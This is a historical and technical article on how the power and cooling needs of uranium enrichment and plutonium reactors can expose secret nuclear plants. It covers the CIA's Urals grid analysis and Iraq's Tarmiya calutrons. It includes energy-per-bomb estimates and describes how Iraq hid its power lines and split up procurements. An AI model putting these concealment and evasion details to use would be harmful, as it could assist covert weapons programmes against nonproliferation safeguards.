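# Electric power and cooling as clues to secret nuclear facilities, from Iraq's calutrons to the age of AI data centres

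## Why making bomb material takes power and gives off heat

Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons use a good deal of energy and have to get rid of it as heat. Power lines and substations bring the energy in, and cooling towers, ponds, river outfalls and roof vents let the heat out. A government can put a factory behind a fence or under a hill, but these connections are harder to hide. Since the early decades of the nuclear age, intelligence agencies and, later, independent analysts have used them to look for undeclared plants. Specialists call an observable by-product of this kind a signature. Its strength varies widely with the method. One way of making a bomb's worth of uranium in a year uses as much electricity as a small town, while another uses about as much as an office building. The same questions now arise for the data centres in which companies train AI models,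 which also use power and give off heat on a large scale.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges all members except the five recognised nuclear powers to put their nuclear material under safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A hidden plant escapes that system. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, judged that secret production of bomb material had probably become a greater danger than diversion of material from inspected plants. It also judged that production offers the best chance of detecting a weapons programme, because making and assembling the other parts of a bomb leaves far fewer traces.

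### Two routes, four kinds of plant

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in mass. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually to about 90 per cent for a bomb. Because the isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, most enrichment methods rely on their small difference in mass. Bombs can also be made with plutonium, which a reactor can produce from uranium-238. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, as 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium.

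Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The number of SWU depends only on the amount and uranium-235 concentration of each stream going in and coming out, so it is the same for every enrichment method. Methods differ in their specific energy consumption, the kilowatt-hours of electricity they use per SWU.

A calutron separates isotopes with a magnet. It vaporises a uranium compound, charges the atoms, accelerates them through a high voltage and sends them through a vacuum tank between the poles of a large electromagnet. The lighter atoms follow a slightly tighter curve, so the two isotopes land in separate collectors. Two or three passes are enough for weapon-grade uranium, but the beams carry very little material, and the magnets and pumps run all the time. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the American "Alpha" machines of the Second World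 War each used more than 50 kW and yielded about a third of a gram of uranium-235 a day, and the method takes 20,000 to 30,000 kWh per SWU. The wartime bomb project borrowed about 13,300 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury for the magnet coils, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *Fuel Enrichment*. Calutrons were old technology by the 1980s and exporters hardly controlled the parts, which helps to explain why Iraq chose them for its plant at Tarmiya.

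Gaseous diffusion uses uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas at moderate temperatures. Molecules containing uranium-235 move on average 0.4 per cent faster than the others, so they pass slightly more often through the pores of a thin barrier. *Enrichment processes*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes what happens in one stage. About half the gas passes through the barrier and loses pressure, so a compressor must raise its pressure again for the next stage. Compression heats the gas, and a heat exchanger must remove that heat to stop the temperature from climbing. Each stage enriches the uranium so little that a plant making weapon-grade material repeats the cycle more than 3,500 times, recirculating most of the gas again and again. The process uses 2,300 to 3,000 kWh per separative work unit (SWU).

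A gas centrifuge spins the same gas in a fast, thin-walled rotor, so that the heavier molecules crowd towards the wall. SIPRI's model machine is 1.5 m long and 20 cm across and turns 800 times a second, which presses the gas outwards with more than 250,000 times the force of gravity. The rotor holds only about a quarter of a gram of uranium. It spins in a vacuum, with a magnetic bearing at the top, so once it is up to speed the motor does little more than make up for friction. The machine delivers about 15 SWU a year and, at 200 kWh per SWU, runs on about 350 watts. Estimates for centrifuges of that generation range from 100 to 300 kWh per SWU; ENEA (2007), the Italian energy research agency, gives 50 to 60.

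A plutonium-production reactor gets its energy from the uranium itself. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases heat and two or three neutrons. One neutron must split another nucleus, or the reaction dies out. Uranium-238 captures some of the others and within days becomes plutonium-239. Natural uranium will sustain this reaction if graphite or heavy water surrounds the fuel and slows the neutrons down. A country taking this route therefore doesn't need an enrichment plant, but it does need a reprocessing plant, where chemists dissolve the used fuel behind heavy shielding and extract the plutonium. For weapons, operators remove the fuel early, because long exposure builds up other plutonium isotopes that make a bomb harder to design.

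### Where the energy goes

Almost none of the electricity that enters an enrichment plant stays in the product. The standard formula for the entropy of mixing puts the theoretical minimum work needed to separate 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium at well under one kilowatt-hour. Real plants use from a few hundred thousand to more than a hundred million kilowatt-hours, and the difference ends up as heat in the gas, metal and air. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, calculate that a diffusion plant turns more than 90 per cent of its electricity into compression heat, which leaves through cooling towers or a nearby body of water. Most of the rest becomes heat from motors, cables and lighting, which warms the building. To a good approximation, an enrichment plant's electric power in megawatts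 (MWe) therefore equals its heat output in megawatts (MWt).

A reactor uses electricity to run its controls and its coolant pumps or fans, but this load is small compared with the heat from fission. The heat is nearly proportional to the plutonium produced. Splitting about one gram of uranium-235 releases roughly one megawatt-day of heat, and, by the Office of Technology Assessment's rule, a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day. Better engineering can cut an enrichment plant's power demand many times over, but it cannot do the same for a reactor's heat, because the neutrons that make the plutonium come from the same fissions that release the heat.

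### One bomb's worth a year

A worked example puts numbers on this. Zhang and von Hippel take 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, with 0.25 per cent uranium-235 left in the waste, or "tails". The separative work follows from a formula:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(e) = (2e − 1) × ln[e / (1 − e)]

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in them. The plant takes in 194.7 kg of natural uranium and discards 193.7 kg for each kilogram of product. V is 1.76 for the product, 5.96 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed, so the formula gives about 208 SWU per kilogram of product. Making 25 kg of product therefore takes about 5,200 SWU and nearly five tonnes of natural uranium.

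At 2,500 kWh per SWU, a diffusion plant would use 13 million kWh. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of about 1.5 MWe. The other enrichment figures in the table come from the same division.

| Method | kWh per SWU | Average electric power | Heat to reject | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calutrons, wartime US type | 20,000–30,000 | 12–18 MWe | 12–18 MWt | Office of Technology Assessment |
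| Gaseous diffusion | 2,300–3,000 | 1.4–1.8 MWe | 1.4–1.8 MWt | SIPRI |
| Centrifuges, older estimates | 100–300 | 60–180 kW | 60–180 kW | SIPRI |
| Centrifuges, more efficient | 50–60 | 30–36 kW | 30–36 kW | ENEA |
| Reactor, 8 kg of plutonium | does not apply | small: pumps or fans | about 30 MWt | Zhang and von Hippel |

The calutron row is the least settled. Some authors give 3,000 to 4,000 kWh per SWU, which would reduce the load to about 2 MWe, but the Office of Technology Assessment says only much improved machines, with several beams or permanent magnets, would reach that. Its wartime data support the higher range. If each Alpha machine collected a third of a gram of uranium-235 a day, about 185 would have to run all year to collect the 22.5 kg in the example. They would draw more than 9 MWe for the first pass alone, which reached about 20 per cent enrichment. A similar check supports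 the centrifuge row, since about 340 of SIPRI's model machines would supply 5,200 SWU and together draw some 120 kW. The reactor's 30 MWt is a rounded figure. Running 90 per cent of the time, such a reactor would make about 10 kg of plutonium a year, a little more than the 8 kg required.

The example counts 25 kg of uranium metal. If the 25 kg referred only to the uranium-235 in the metal, as in the IAEA's count, every enrichment figure would rise by about 11 per cent. Leaving 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste lowers the separative work to 193 SWU per kilogram but uses more natural uranium. Programmes that want several bombs a year, or one bomb in six months, need proportionately more power. Starting with partly enriched uranium makes the biggest difference. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, feeding a plant with low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of power reactors,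 can more than double its output of weapon-grade material. A secret plant with a stock of such fuel could therefore produce the same amount with less than half the electricity.

Centrifuges have almost entirely replaced diffusion because they use much less power. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* reports only minor exceptions, such as a small diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu that Argentina restarted in 2010 and that stopped production again in 2018. A country that starts a secret enrichment programme now would most likely build a centrifuge plant, whose power use and heat are the hardest to detect.

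### Supply, heat rejection and records

Signatures of power and heat fall into three groups. Supply signatures are the equipment that brings energy in: high-voltage lines, the substation that steps the voltage down, and any on-site generators, with their fuel tanks and exhausts. They matter most for calutrons and diffusion, since a centrifuge plant of the size in the table could run off an ordinary local connection. An operator who wants to stay off the grid can generate power on site, but this adds heat. If a generator turns a third of its fuel energy into electricity, as nuclear power stations do, supplying a diffusion plant with 1.5 MWe releases another 3 MWt at the generator.

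A reactor's waste heat leaves different signatures depending on how the plant gets rid of it. With once-through cooling, the plant draws water from a river or lake, warms it and returns it. Zhang and von Hippel calculate a flow of 16 cubic metres a second for every 1,000 MWt if the water warms by 15 °C, so the 30 MWt reactor would need about half a cubic metre a second, along with an intake, a pumping station and an outfall. A cooling pond for the same reactor would cover about a tenth of a square kilometre. A wet cooling tower loses most of its heat by evaporating water, up to about 1,000 tonnes a day for 30 MWt, and the vapour often shows as a white plume. A dry tower gives off no vapour but has to be considerably larger. Some tall towers rely on the buoyancy of warm air, while lower ones use fans, as do the towers at Israel's Dimona reactor and Pakistan's at Khushab. A reactor can also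 be cooled by blowing air straight through the core, and the Office of Technology Assessment used an air-cooled 30 MWt reactor as its example of a cheap plutonium programme.

Enrichment plants leave similar but fainter traces. The gas in a diffusion plant must stay hot, typically above 70 °C, or it would solidify in the pipes, so the process halls get very warm and large plants have long rows of roof vents. Centrifuge plants usually circulate chilled air and pass the heat to radiators or small cooling towers on the roof. An operator can move heat underground, spread it through a large volume of water or dilute a plume with dry air, but the plant must still release all of it. Whether a satellite can detect the heat depends on temperature, area and weather.

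Electricity use also leaves records, such as meter readings, bills, and the dispatch logs in which grid operators note which power station supplied how much and when. These may be kept far from the plant, so an analyst can sometimes learn from them without going near the site. They also show how power use changes over time, which a single photograph cannot. A diffusion plant has to fill thousands of stages with gas before the first weapon-grade uranium comes out. Zhang and von Hippel estimate that this takes two to three months, and SIPRI estimates a year or more. On either estimate, a log would show a heavy, steady load long before the plant had made any weapon-grade uranium. A centrifuge cascade settles within minutes once its rotors are at speed, so its operator could stop and start production without leaving much of a pattern. Records are less dependable when the government hiding the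 plant also owns the utility that keeps them, as is often the case.

### Noticing a plant and knowing what it is

Power use and cooling are much better for detecting a facility than for identifying what it does. A megawatt of heat warms a river by the same amount whether it comes from compressors full of uranium gas or from a paper mill. Ordinary industry, hospitals, cold stores and data centres all have substations, chillers and cooling towers, and there are many more of them than there are secret nuclear plants. The problem is worst for centrifuges, which use little power. Zhang and von Hippel give the average consumption of a US office building as about 70 watts per square metre, so the 60 to 180 kW in the table would serve an office of roughly 900 to 2,600 square metres, and there are too many buildings of that size to investigate them all.

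Analysts can narrow the possible explanations for a site's energy use by comparing it with the site's declared purpose. A load that never varies between day and night, a substation far too big for the workshop beside it, or a building that gives off 30 MWt of heat and sends out no electricity all need explaining. The explanation may still be innocent, since a research reactor gives off the same heat as a production reactor of equal power. Ordinary power and cooling are even weaker evidence that a site is harmless. A site with no unusual power line or cooling plant may have no calutrons, but it could hold several hundred centrifuges.

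Establishing what a site is usually takes other kinds of evidence. Human sources, such as defectors, spies and employees who talk, can describe what happens inside a building, as the technician Mordechai Vanunu did for Israel's programme in the 1980s. Procurement records show who has bought specialised goods. In 1992, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, a court in Philadelphia convicted a Pakistani general of conspiring to export maraging steel, a very strong alloy for centrifuges. Environmental sampling, the collection of dust, soil or swipes from surfaces, can pick up traces of the nuclear material itself. *Developing Signatures-Based Safeguards for Enrichment Facilities*, by Shoman, Honnold and colleagues, lists it among the methods inspectors use to detect changes in enrichment. A swipe comes closest to proof, but somebody has to know which building to swipe and get permission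 to enter it.

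## 1943–1980s: enrichment plants found through the electricity grid

The expectation that a secret enrichment plant would be easy to find through its power supply goes back to the first plants the United States built. In 1942 the planners of the wartime bomb project chose the Knoxville area of Tennessee before they knew which processes they would use there, because they assumed electricity would be their main requirement. They wanted a dependable 150 MW by the end of 1943, according to History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987), written for the US Department of Energy. Officials of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power producer, recommended the location, which became Oak Ridge.

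Oak Ridge came to need about twice the power its planners had requested. Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* reconstructs the demand from the Army's official history and the project's records. By mid-1945 the lines into Oak Ridge could deliver 310 MW, of which 200 MW was for Y-12, the calutron plant. In August 1945, the peak month of the war, the whole complex used about 200 million kWh, an average of 269 MW. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the project's construction district, later wrote that Oak Ridge had consumed one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States, and a government booklet repeated the claim. Reed puts the real share at about 0.9 per cent. He suspects that Nichols was thinking of TVA's system alone, since 310 MW was about an eighth of its capacity. An analyst with only national totals could easily have missed a load of 0.9 per cent, but it would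 have been hard to overlook in the accounts of the utility that served it.

Diffusion soon replaced the calutrons, and power demand grew. K-25, the first diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, had its own large steam power station, which the builders started before the plant itself. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office, they did so because generating equipment took a long time to obtain and the station would still be useful if diffusion failed.

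When the Korean War increased demand for bomb material, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons complex, looked for a second diffusion site. Electricity made up 85 to 90 per cent of a diffusion plant's operating costs, according to History Associates, so the commission considered power supply first. Each candidate region had to supply 330 MW immediately and have room for another 750 to 1,000 MW of new generation. The site also needed at least 75 cubic feet (about two cubic metres) of water a second. The commission chose Paducah, Kentucky, and a consortium of utilities agreed to build a power station seven miles away. A third diffusion site followed at Portsmouth, Ohio.

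According to EBSCO's *Kentucky's uranium enrichment facility*, Paducah used about 3,000 MW, roughly ten times the wartime supply to all of Oak Ridge. Richard Rhodes writes in *Dark Sun*, a popular history of the hydrogen bomb, that the AEC was consuming 6.7 per cent of US electrical power by 1957. His figure covers everything the commission ran, including reactors and laboratories, but it is plausible, since a steady 3,000 MW comes to 26 billion kWh a year, nearly a tenth of what the entire country had generated annually during the war.

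### Reading the Urals power board

American intelligence officers expected Soviet plants to need power on a similar scale. One of them, Henry Lowenhaupt of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), believed that aerial photographs of a separation plant would show how much electricity and cooling water it used. He recounts in the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* that he helped to get a formal proposal made for a bomber to fly from Iran over the Urals and ditch beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had refused permission by the end of 1949.

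The CIA eventually got its first good estimate from a magazine photograph. Lowenhaupt (1967) described how in *The Decryption of a Picture*, an article in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, that was then classified Secret. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves showed him a photograph from the Soviet weekly *Ogonëk* of the room in Sverdlovsk from which engineers controlled the Urals power system. A large board on the wall looked like a diagram of the main power stations, substations and lines. Reeves had controlled Boston's power supply from a similar room. The censors had taped over the names and meters, and somebody had cropped the picture.

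The CIA already knew of three closed atomic sites in the region: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a gaseous diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk and an unidentified facility near Nizhnyaya Tura. Reeves had to work out how much power each one received. Economic analysts at the agency were trying to do this by subtracting ordinary users' consumption from an area's estimated total generation. Managers doubted that either approach would give reliable figures.

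At first, nobody at the agency knew what the symbols on the board meant, how much of the Urals it covered or which way was north. Reeves started with one long panel, which he recognised because its lines connected in the same pattern as those in a trade-journal diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm. Soviet publications had reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a "South Substation" serving Sverdlovsk, and that a third line arrived there from a power station near Chelyabinsk. He followed these lines across the board to identify the panels at their ends.

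He could then test his reading. If certain dots stood for generators, one of the newly named power stations had eight and another had five, the same numbers a British delegation had reported after visiting both in 1957.

The rest took about five months. By his own count, Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, the accounts of 11 returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals contained a diagram of the 1945 network. Camera balloons that drifted across the country had photographed the strips cleared through the forest, and Reeves judged from the width of one strip that it probably carried two lines. He also found a second copy of the *Ogonëk* picture, cropped slightly higher, and inferred from it that there was a 220-kilovolt substation at Verkh Neyvinsk.

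The Soviet technical press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station to Sverdlovsk, but the board showed only one entering South Substation from the north. The anniversary book gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. Both lines went to the diffusion plant there, and only one continued south. Photographs from a balloon later recovered from the water off Iceland showed the route bypassing the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Lowenhaupt concluded that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station existed only to supply the two atomic sites.

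Reeves gave his estimates in April 1959. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites.

| Site | Estimated supply | Evidence from the U-2 flight |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk, gaseous diffusion | 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 per cent | Estimate about 10 per cent too high |
| Kyshtym, plutonium | 150 MW, plus or minus 30 per cent | None: cloud covered the site |
| Nizhnyaya Tura, unidentified | Up to 100 MW | A plant for making and storing nuclear weapons |

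The photographs also settled an argument about the dots on the substation panels by showing that they were switches, as Reeves had thought, and not transformers. Switches don't indicate how much power is supplied, so he had calculated the supply from the lines and generating stations. If he had treated the dots as transformers and added up their capacity, his estimate would have been wrong.

The result was impressive, but the check on it was weaker than a meter reading. The CIA derived its corrected figure from photographs of equipment, and Lowenhaupt was writing about a colleague he admired. Later knowledge supports the general picture. *Cold War Atomic Intel*, published in the same journal decades later, lists Ozersk, Novouralsk and Lesnoy, the present names of the three closed towns, as places where the Soviet Union began building plants for bomb material in 1946–47. Lowenhaupt, however,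 describes the plant at Lesnoy, near Nizhnyaya Tura, as a weapons plant. Reeves's figure of up to 100 MW could not have shown which description was right.

### Why the method worked, and where it stopped

Several conditions in the Urals helped Reeves. A diffusion plant runs day and night at a nearly constant load, so the capacity of its lines and power stations is a fair guide to how much power it uses. Lowenhaupt notes that Reeves could work directly in megawatts, whereas economists used kilowatt-hours, which suited the varying loads of normal industry. The loads were also so large that Soviet planners had built generating stations for them, as the Americans had near Paducah. Few other customers needed as much power, and Reeves picked out the atomic sites on the board partly because they had large substations that no city required. The main other large consumer in the area was an aluminium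 works at Kamensk, whose power station the CIA knew about.

Reeves also had the advantage that the CIA had already located and identified the plant, and he used the grid to estimate its size. Such knowledge often came from people. For example, a US Navy report published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes a dinner conversation with Heinz Barwich, a German physicist who had won a Stalin Prize for helping the Soviet Union to enrich uranium. Reeves's method would have been much harder to use to find unknown plants, because his margin of error at Verkh Neyvinsk was 150 MW in either direction, about a hundred times the 1.5 MWe that a diffusion plant making one bomb's worth a year would draw.

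Even for a known plant, power is an uncertain guide to output. Lowenhaupt wrote that a plant's output of bomb material is directly proportional to the power it consumes, but this holds for a diffusion plant only while its equipment stays the same. Jordan (1967), the superintendent of the Oak Ridge plant, explained in his talk *The Oak Ridge Gaseous Diffusion Plant* that better barriers and compressors let operators get either more enrichment from the same power or the same enrichment from less. He estimated that the newer American plants cost about 400 million dollars a year less to run than plants of the wartime design would have. An analyst who knew the megawatts but not the quality of the barriers could badly misjudge a plant's output. Power was an even weaker guide at Kyshtym, because a reactor uses electricity mainly for its pumps.

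At 2,500 kWh per SWU, a constant 1,000 MW is enough for about 3.5 million SWU a year. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, that would produce weapon-grade uranium for about 670 bombs, or about 335 if Soviet equipment used twice as much electricity per SWU. The same enrichment work could instead produce roughly 900 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3 per cent, the level ordinary power reactors need, and the substations would look the same. The CIA could identify Verkh Neyvinsk as a weapons plant because it knew why the Soviet Union wanted uranium in the 1950s.

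Cloud hampered a later attempt to extend the work with satellite pictures. According to a CIA photo-interpretation report on the Urals power network, cloud covered the whole area between Nizhnyaya Tura and Verkh Neyvinsk, but the satellite added considerable data to the earlier aircraft photographs west of a line from Verkh Neyvinsk through Sverdlovsk to Zlatoust.

### The exception that specialists already knew

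By about 1980, large-scale enrichment in the United States had meant gaseous diffusion for about thirty years, with a power station or two beside the plants. It was natural to expect that any country enriching uranium for weapons would need an electricity supply too big to hide. That expectation assumed plants on the scale of those built to fill the superpowers' arsenals, and it assumed that diffusion would remain the preferred method. Some of the people who ran the American plants had doubted the second assumption for two decades.

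The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes an early AEC study which warned that building a secret centrifuge plant for highly enriched uranium would "not be too difficult". In *Nth Power Evaluation* (1964), Levin, Powers and Von Halle at Oak Ridge estimated what two sizes of plant would require. An "Nth power" was the next country to acquire the bomb. A plant making 50 kg of uranium-235 a year, enough for two bombs, would need 0.5 to 8.4 MW depending on the centrifuge, and one making 500 kg would need 2.9 to 21 MW. They thought that hiding the smaller plant "should present no problems", since it would cover at most three-quarters of an acre and a year's waste would fit in a few cylinders inside the building.

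Diffusion at the efficiency of the big American plants would need about 3.3 MW to supply the separative work for 50 kg of uranium-235, so the poorest centrifuge in the study would have saved no electricity. The best would have used less than a sixth as much as diffusion, but the study included designs not expected for another five to ten years. For an analyst in Reeves's position, the difference hardly mattered, since even 8.4 MW was less than a hundredth of the load at Verkh Neyvinsk and well within his margin of error.

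The United States responded by agreeing with its allies in 1960 to put centrifuge technology under secrecy controls, according to Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. A 2013 paper presented to the American Historical Association argues that US arms control specialists recognised from the start that classification could not prevent the technology from spreading. By the end of the 1960s, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were moving to combine their centrifuge work, according to a document collection on the history site Bunk.

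In 1977 the President announced that the next American enrichment plant would be a centrifuge plant instead of the diffusion extension that Congress had authorised at Portsmouth. One reason was the difficulty of obtaining power for a diffusion plant, according to *Benefits and Risks*, a 1978 review by GAO, the congressional audit office.

Levin and colleagues judged that the least industrialised states would have to buy centrifuges abroad and bring in foreign advisers, and probably could not keep a centrifuge plant completely secret. They suggested that these states might do better with sweep diffusion, a simpler process in which a stream of vapour drags the heavier molecules along. Its equipment was mostly pipes, pumps and evaporators, but it would use about as much electricity as gaseous diffusion.

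## 1982–1991: Iraq's calutron plants and the buried power line

Iraq's secret enrichment programme of the 1980s relied mainly on calutrons, which need more electricity than any other enrichment method. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up, because Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Iraqi scientists had already begun comparing ways to enrich uranium, and after the raid the country's leaders decided to pursue enrichment in secret. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran the programme, later told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the attack, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997). Albright, an American analyst, took part in the inspections.

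An Iraqi evaluation finished late in 1981 ranked calutrons first and gaseous diffusion second, and rejected centrifuges as too difficult. The United States had declassified almost all of its wartime calutron work by the mid-1950s, and the main equipment was not on international export control lists. Calutrons had no fast-moving parts, which suited engineers with little experience, and one separator could break down without stopping the others. But they took a long time to develop, cost a lot, needed a lot of labour and wasted uranium.

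In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, wrote that calutrons suited Iraq because its power was cheap and abundant and its large hydroelectric stations stood idle much of the time. A country with spare generating capacity can add a heavy load without building a new power station beside it. The Soviet Union built such stations in the Urals, and the United States did so near Paducah.

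Iraqi officials seem to have worried more about their purchases abroad. They told inspectors they gave up gaseous diffusion partly because they could not have obtained the supplies without attracting attention. The CIA's *Iraq* (2002), a secret assessment the agency released in 2023, adds that the power infrastructure needed for a diffusion plant made centrifuges more attractive.

### Two plants from one set of drawings

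Development work began in 1982 at Tuwaitha, Iraq's declared nuclear research centre near Baghdad. By 1987 Jaffar's group had several experimental separators in a building there, and Iraq hired a Yugoslav state company, FDSP, to build a production plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of the capital. Albright, using a contract that inspectors seized, puts the price at about $110 million, plus $55 million for chemical buildings and the power supply station. Davis and Kay estimate that the complex cost $2–3 billion, presumably including its equipment.

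The main process hall, which inspectors called building 33, measured about 80 by 120 metres and had room for 70 large separators. Each had four ion sources and a magnet with poles 4.5 metres across, and would have enriched natural uranium to between 12 and 18 per cent. Building 245 would have held 20 smaller separators to enrich that material to weapon grade.

Estimates of what Tarmiya would have produced differ mainly because they assume different running times. An internal Iraqi study from 1987, analysed by Albright, put output at 12.7 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium. The IAEA's *Informe de la cuarta inspección efectuada por el OIEA en el Iraq* (1991), on its fourth inspection, gave 15 kg for all 90 separators at an average efficiency of 55 per cent. In *Lettre datée du 7 août 1991, adressée au Secrétaire général*, Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations, Al-Anbari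 (1991), asked the agency to replace that figure with 12.2 kg of uranium-235. Davis and Kay estimated 15 to 30 kg. Albright argues that totals above 20 kg assume the separators were enriching uranium almost all the time, when the programme was still struggling to reach 55 per cent.

Even at 15 kg a year, Tarmiya would have needed nearly two years to make one significant quantity. Iraqi planners hoped to reach 40 to 50 kg a year by starting with low-enriched uranium, but they never obtained a supply outside safeguards.

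Iraq fell far short of these plans. It installed eight large separators between February and September 1990 and was assembling another 17 when the Gulf War began in January 1991. In their best month, November 1990, the eight machines produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent. Albright calculates that this was about 5 per cent of the designed output. He gives the plant's total declared production as about 685 grams, while Davis and Kay give 600. Iraq had made no weapon-grade uranium at Tarmiya.

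Iraq built a second plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km north-west of Baghdad, from the Tarmiya drawings. Iraqi engineers did the work without the Yugoslavs and spread the buildings over three sites because of the terrain. According to Albright, construction was 80 to 90 per cent complete when coalition aircraft bombed the plant, and Iraq had installed no separators. Al-Anbari described Ash Sharqat as a replacement site for Tarmiya that Iraq had later decided to use as a plastic-coating factory. Albright reports instead that Iraq planned to install separators there once Tarmiya was fully equipped. He thinks Iraq wanted two plants so that if an enemy found and destroyed one, the other might survive.

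### The underground supply

Davis and Kay describe a 30-kilovolt underground line that brought power to Tarmiya from a major substation several kilometres away. A 175 MW substation on the site distributed it underground to the process buildings. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) rates the distant substation at 150 MWe. Albright mentions a substation about half a kilometre from the plant and says that Iraq buried the lines to conceal how much electricity Tarmiya used. The accounts are consistent if Albright's substation is the one Davis and Kay count as part of the site.

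At 30 kilovolts, a 150 MW load draws about 2,900 amperes. One ordinary cable circuit could not carry that much, so the buried line was probably several circuits side by side.

Inspectors also recorded the capacity inside the buildings. The fullest early account is the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991). Capacity per separator was similar in the two halls at Tarmiya and the experimental building at Tuwaitha.

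| Building | Separators planned or installed | Electrical capacity | Capacity per separator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, building 33 | 70 | 132 MW | 1.9 MW | Davis and Kay |
| Tarmiya, building 33 | 70 | more than 100 MW | more than 1.4 MW | IAEA |
| Tarmiya, building 245 | 20 | about 40 MW | about 2 MW | IAEA |
| Tuwaitha, building 80 | 5 | 7.4 MW | about 1.5 MW | IAEA |

The two halls at Tarmiya together account for about 170 MW, close to the 175 MW that Davis and Kay give for the site's substation. That is nearly as much as the 200 MW supply to Y-12, the wartime calutron plant at Oak Ridge.

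These figures are equipment ratings, however, and the plant could have drawn much less power. Making 13 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year takes about 2,700 SWU on the assumptions of the earlier worked example. At the 20,000 to 30,000 kWh per SWU of the American wartime machines, the average load would be only 6 to 9 MW. Engineers size transformers for peak loads and future expansion, but that alone hardly explains a gap of twenty times or more. Either the Iraqi separators used electricity far less efficiently than the American ones, or Iraq installed much more capacity than it needed. The full plant's load could therefore have been anywhere from about 10 to 175 MW.

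Little of this equipment was obvious from outside. The transformers for building 33 stood indoors, in two buildings on either side of the hall, each transformer behind its own door. FAS writes that the site had no visible electrical capacity and no security fence. Davis and Kay are slightly more cautious, writing that it lacked air defences and multiple outer fences. Inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone, so the plant did not need its own perimeter.

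Burying the cables still left a large substation at the other end. Charles Reeves's reasoning about oversized substations in the Urals might have drawn attention to the Tarmiya area, but only if somebody had tried to account for each of Iraq's substations. Such a substation near a capital city could also have served many ordinary customers.

Iraqi officials told the builders that the plant would make heavy military equipment, using large machine tools that needed a lot of electricity, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *EMIS Procurement*, a web archive from Albright's institute. (EMIS stands for electromagnetic isotope separation, the technical name for the calutron method.) A Yugoslav subcontractor installed the electrical equipment, and the German firm Siemens was among the main suppliers. The builders could not go back inside a group of buildings once they had handed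 it over, so they never saw a separator. FDSP's staff noticed that the Iraqi supervisor often had to consult somebody else on technical questions, and wrongly concluded that a West European company was supplying the technology.

Iraq took similar care over the high-voltage power supplies that accelerate the ions. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500, but few companies made suitable units, and Iraqi officials feared that a large order would alarm the suppliers' governments. They bought about 40, in small batches from seven firms, and copied some of them. In December 1988, the American firm Universal Voltronics agreed to sell Iraq six as part of a contract worth about $1 million. The buyers certified that the units were for radio-frequency equipment and high-voltage testing, uses that matched the units' general specifications, but five of the six had the voltage stability that uranium separation requires.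 Jaffar conceded that Iraq could not build such equipment from scratch because most of the parts had to come from abroad, but individual parts were cheap and easy to buy.

### Where the heat would have gone

Tarmiya's waste heat would have come from its magnets, ion sources, power supplies and pumps. IAEA inspectors found that building 33 had a supply of purified, chilled water. Iraq had imported about 800 tonnes of hollow copper conductor from Finland for the programme's magnet coils. Engineers use hollow conductors so that cooling water can flow through the coil, and the water has to be very pure because ordinary water conducts electricity.

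The purified water would have circulated in a closed loop and passed its heat either to cooling equipment that released it to the air or to water drawn from the Tigris. The IAEA described the supply inside the building but not the final outlet for the heat, so it is unclear which Iraq planned.

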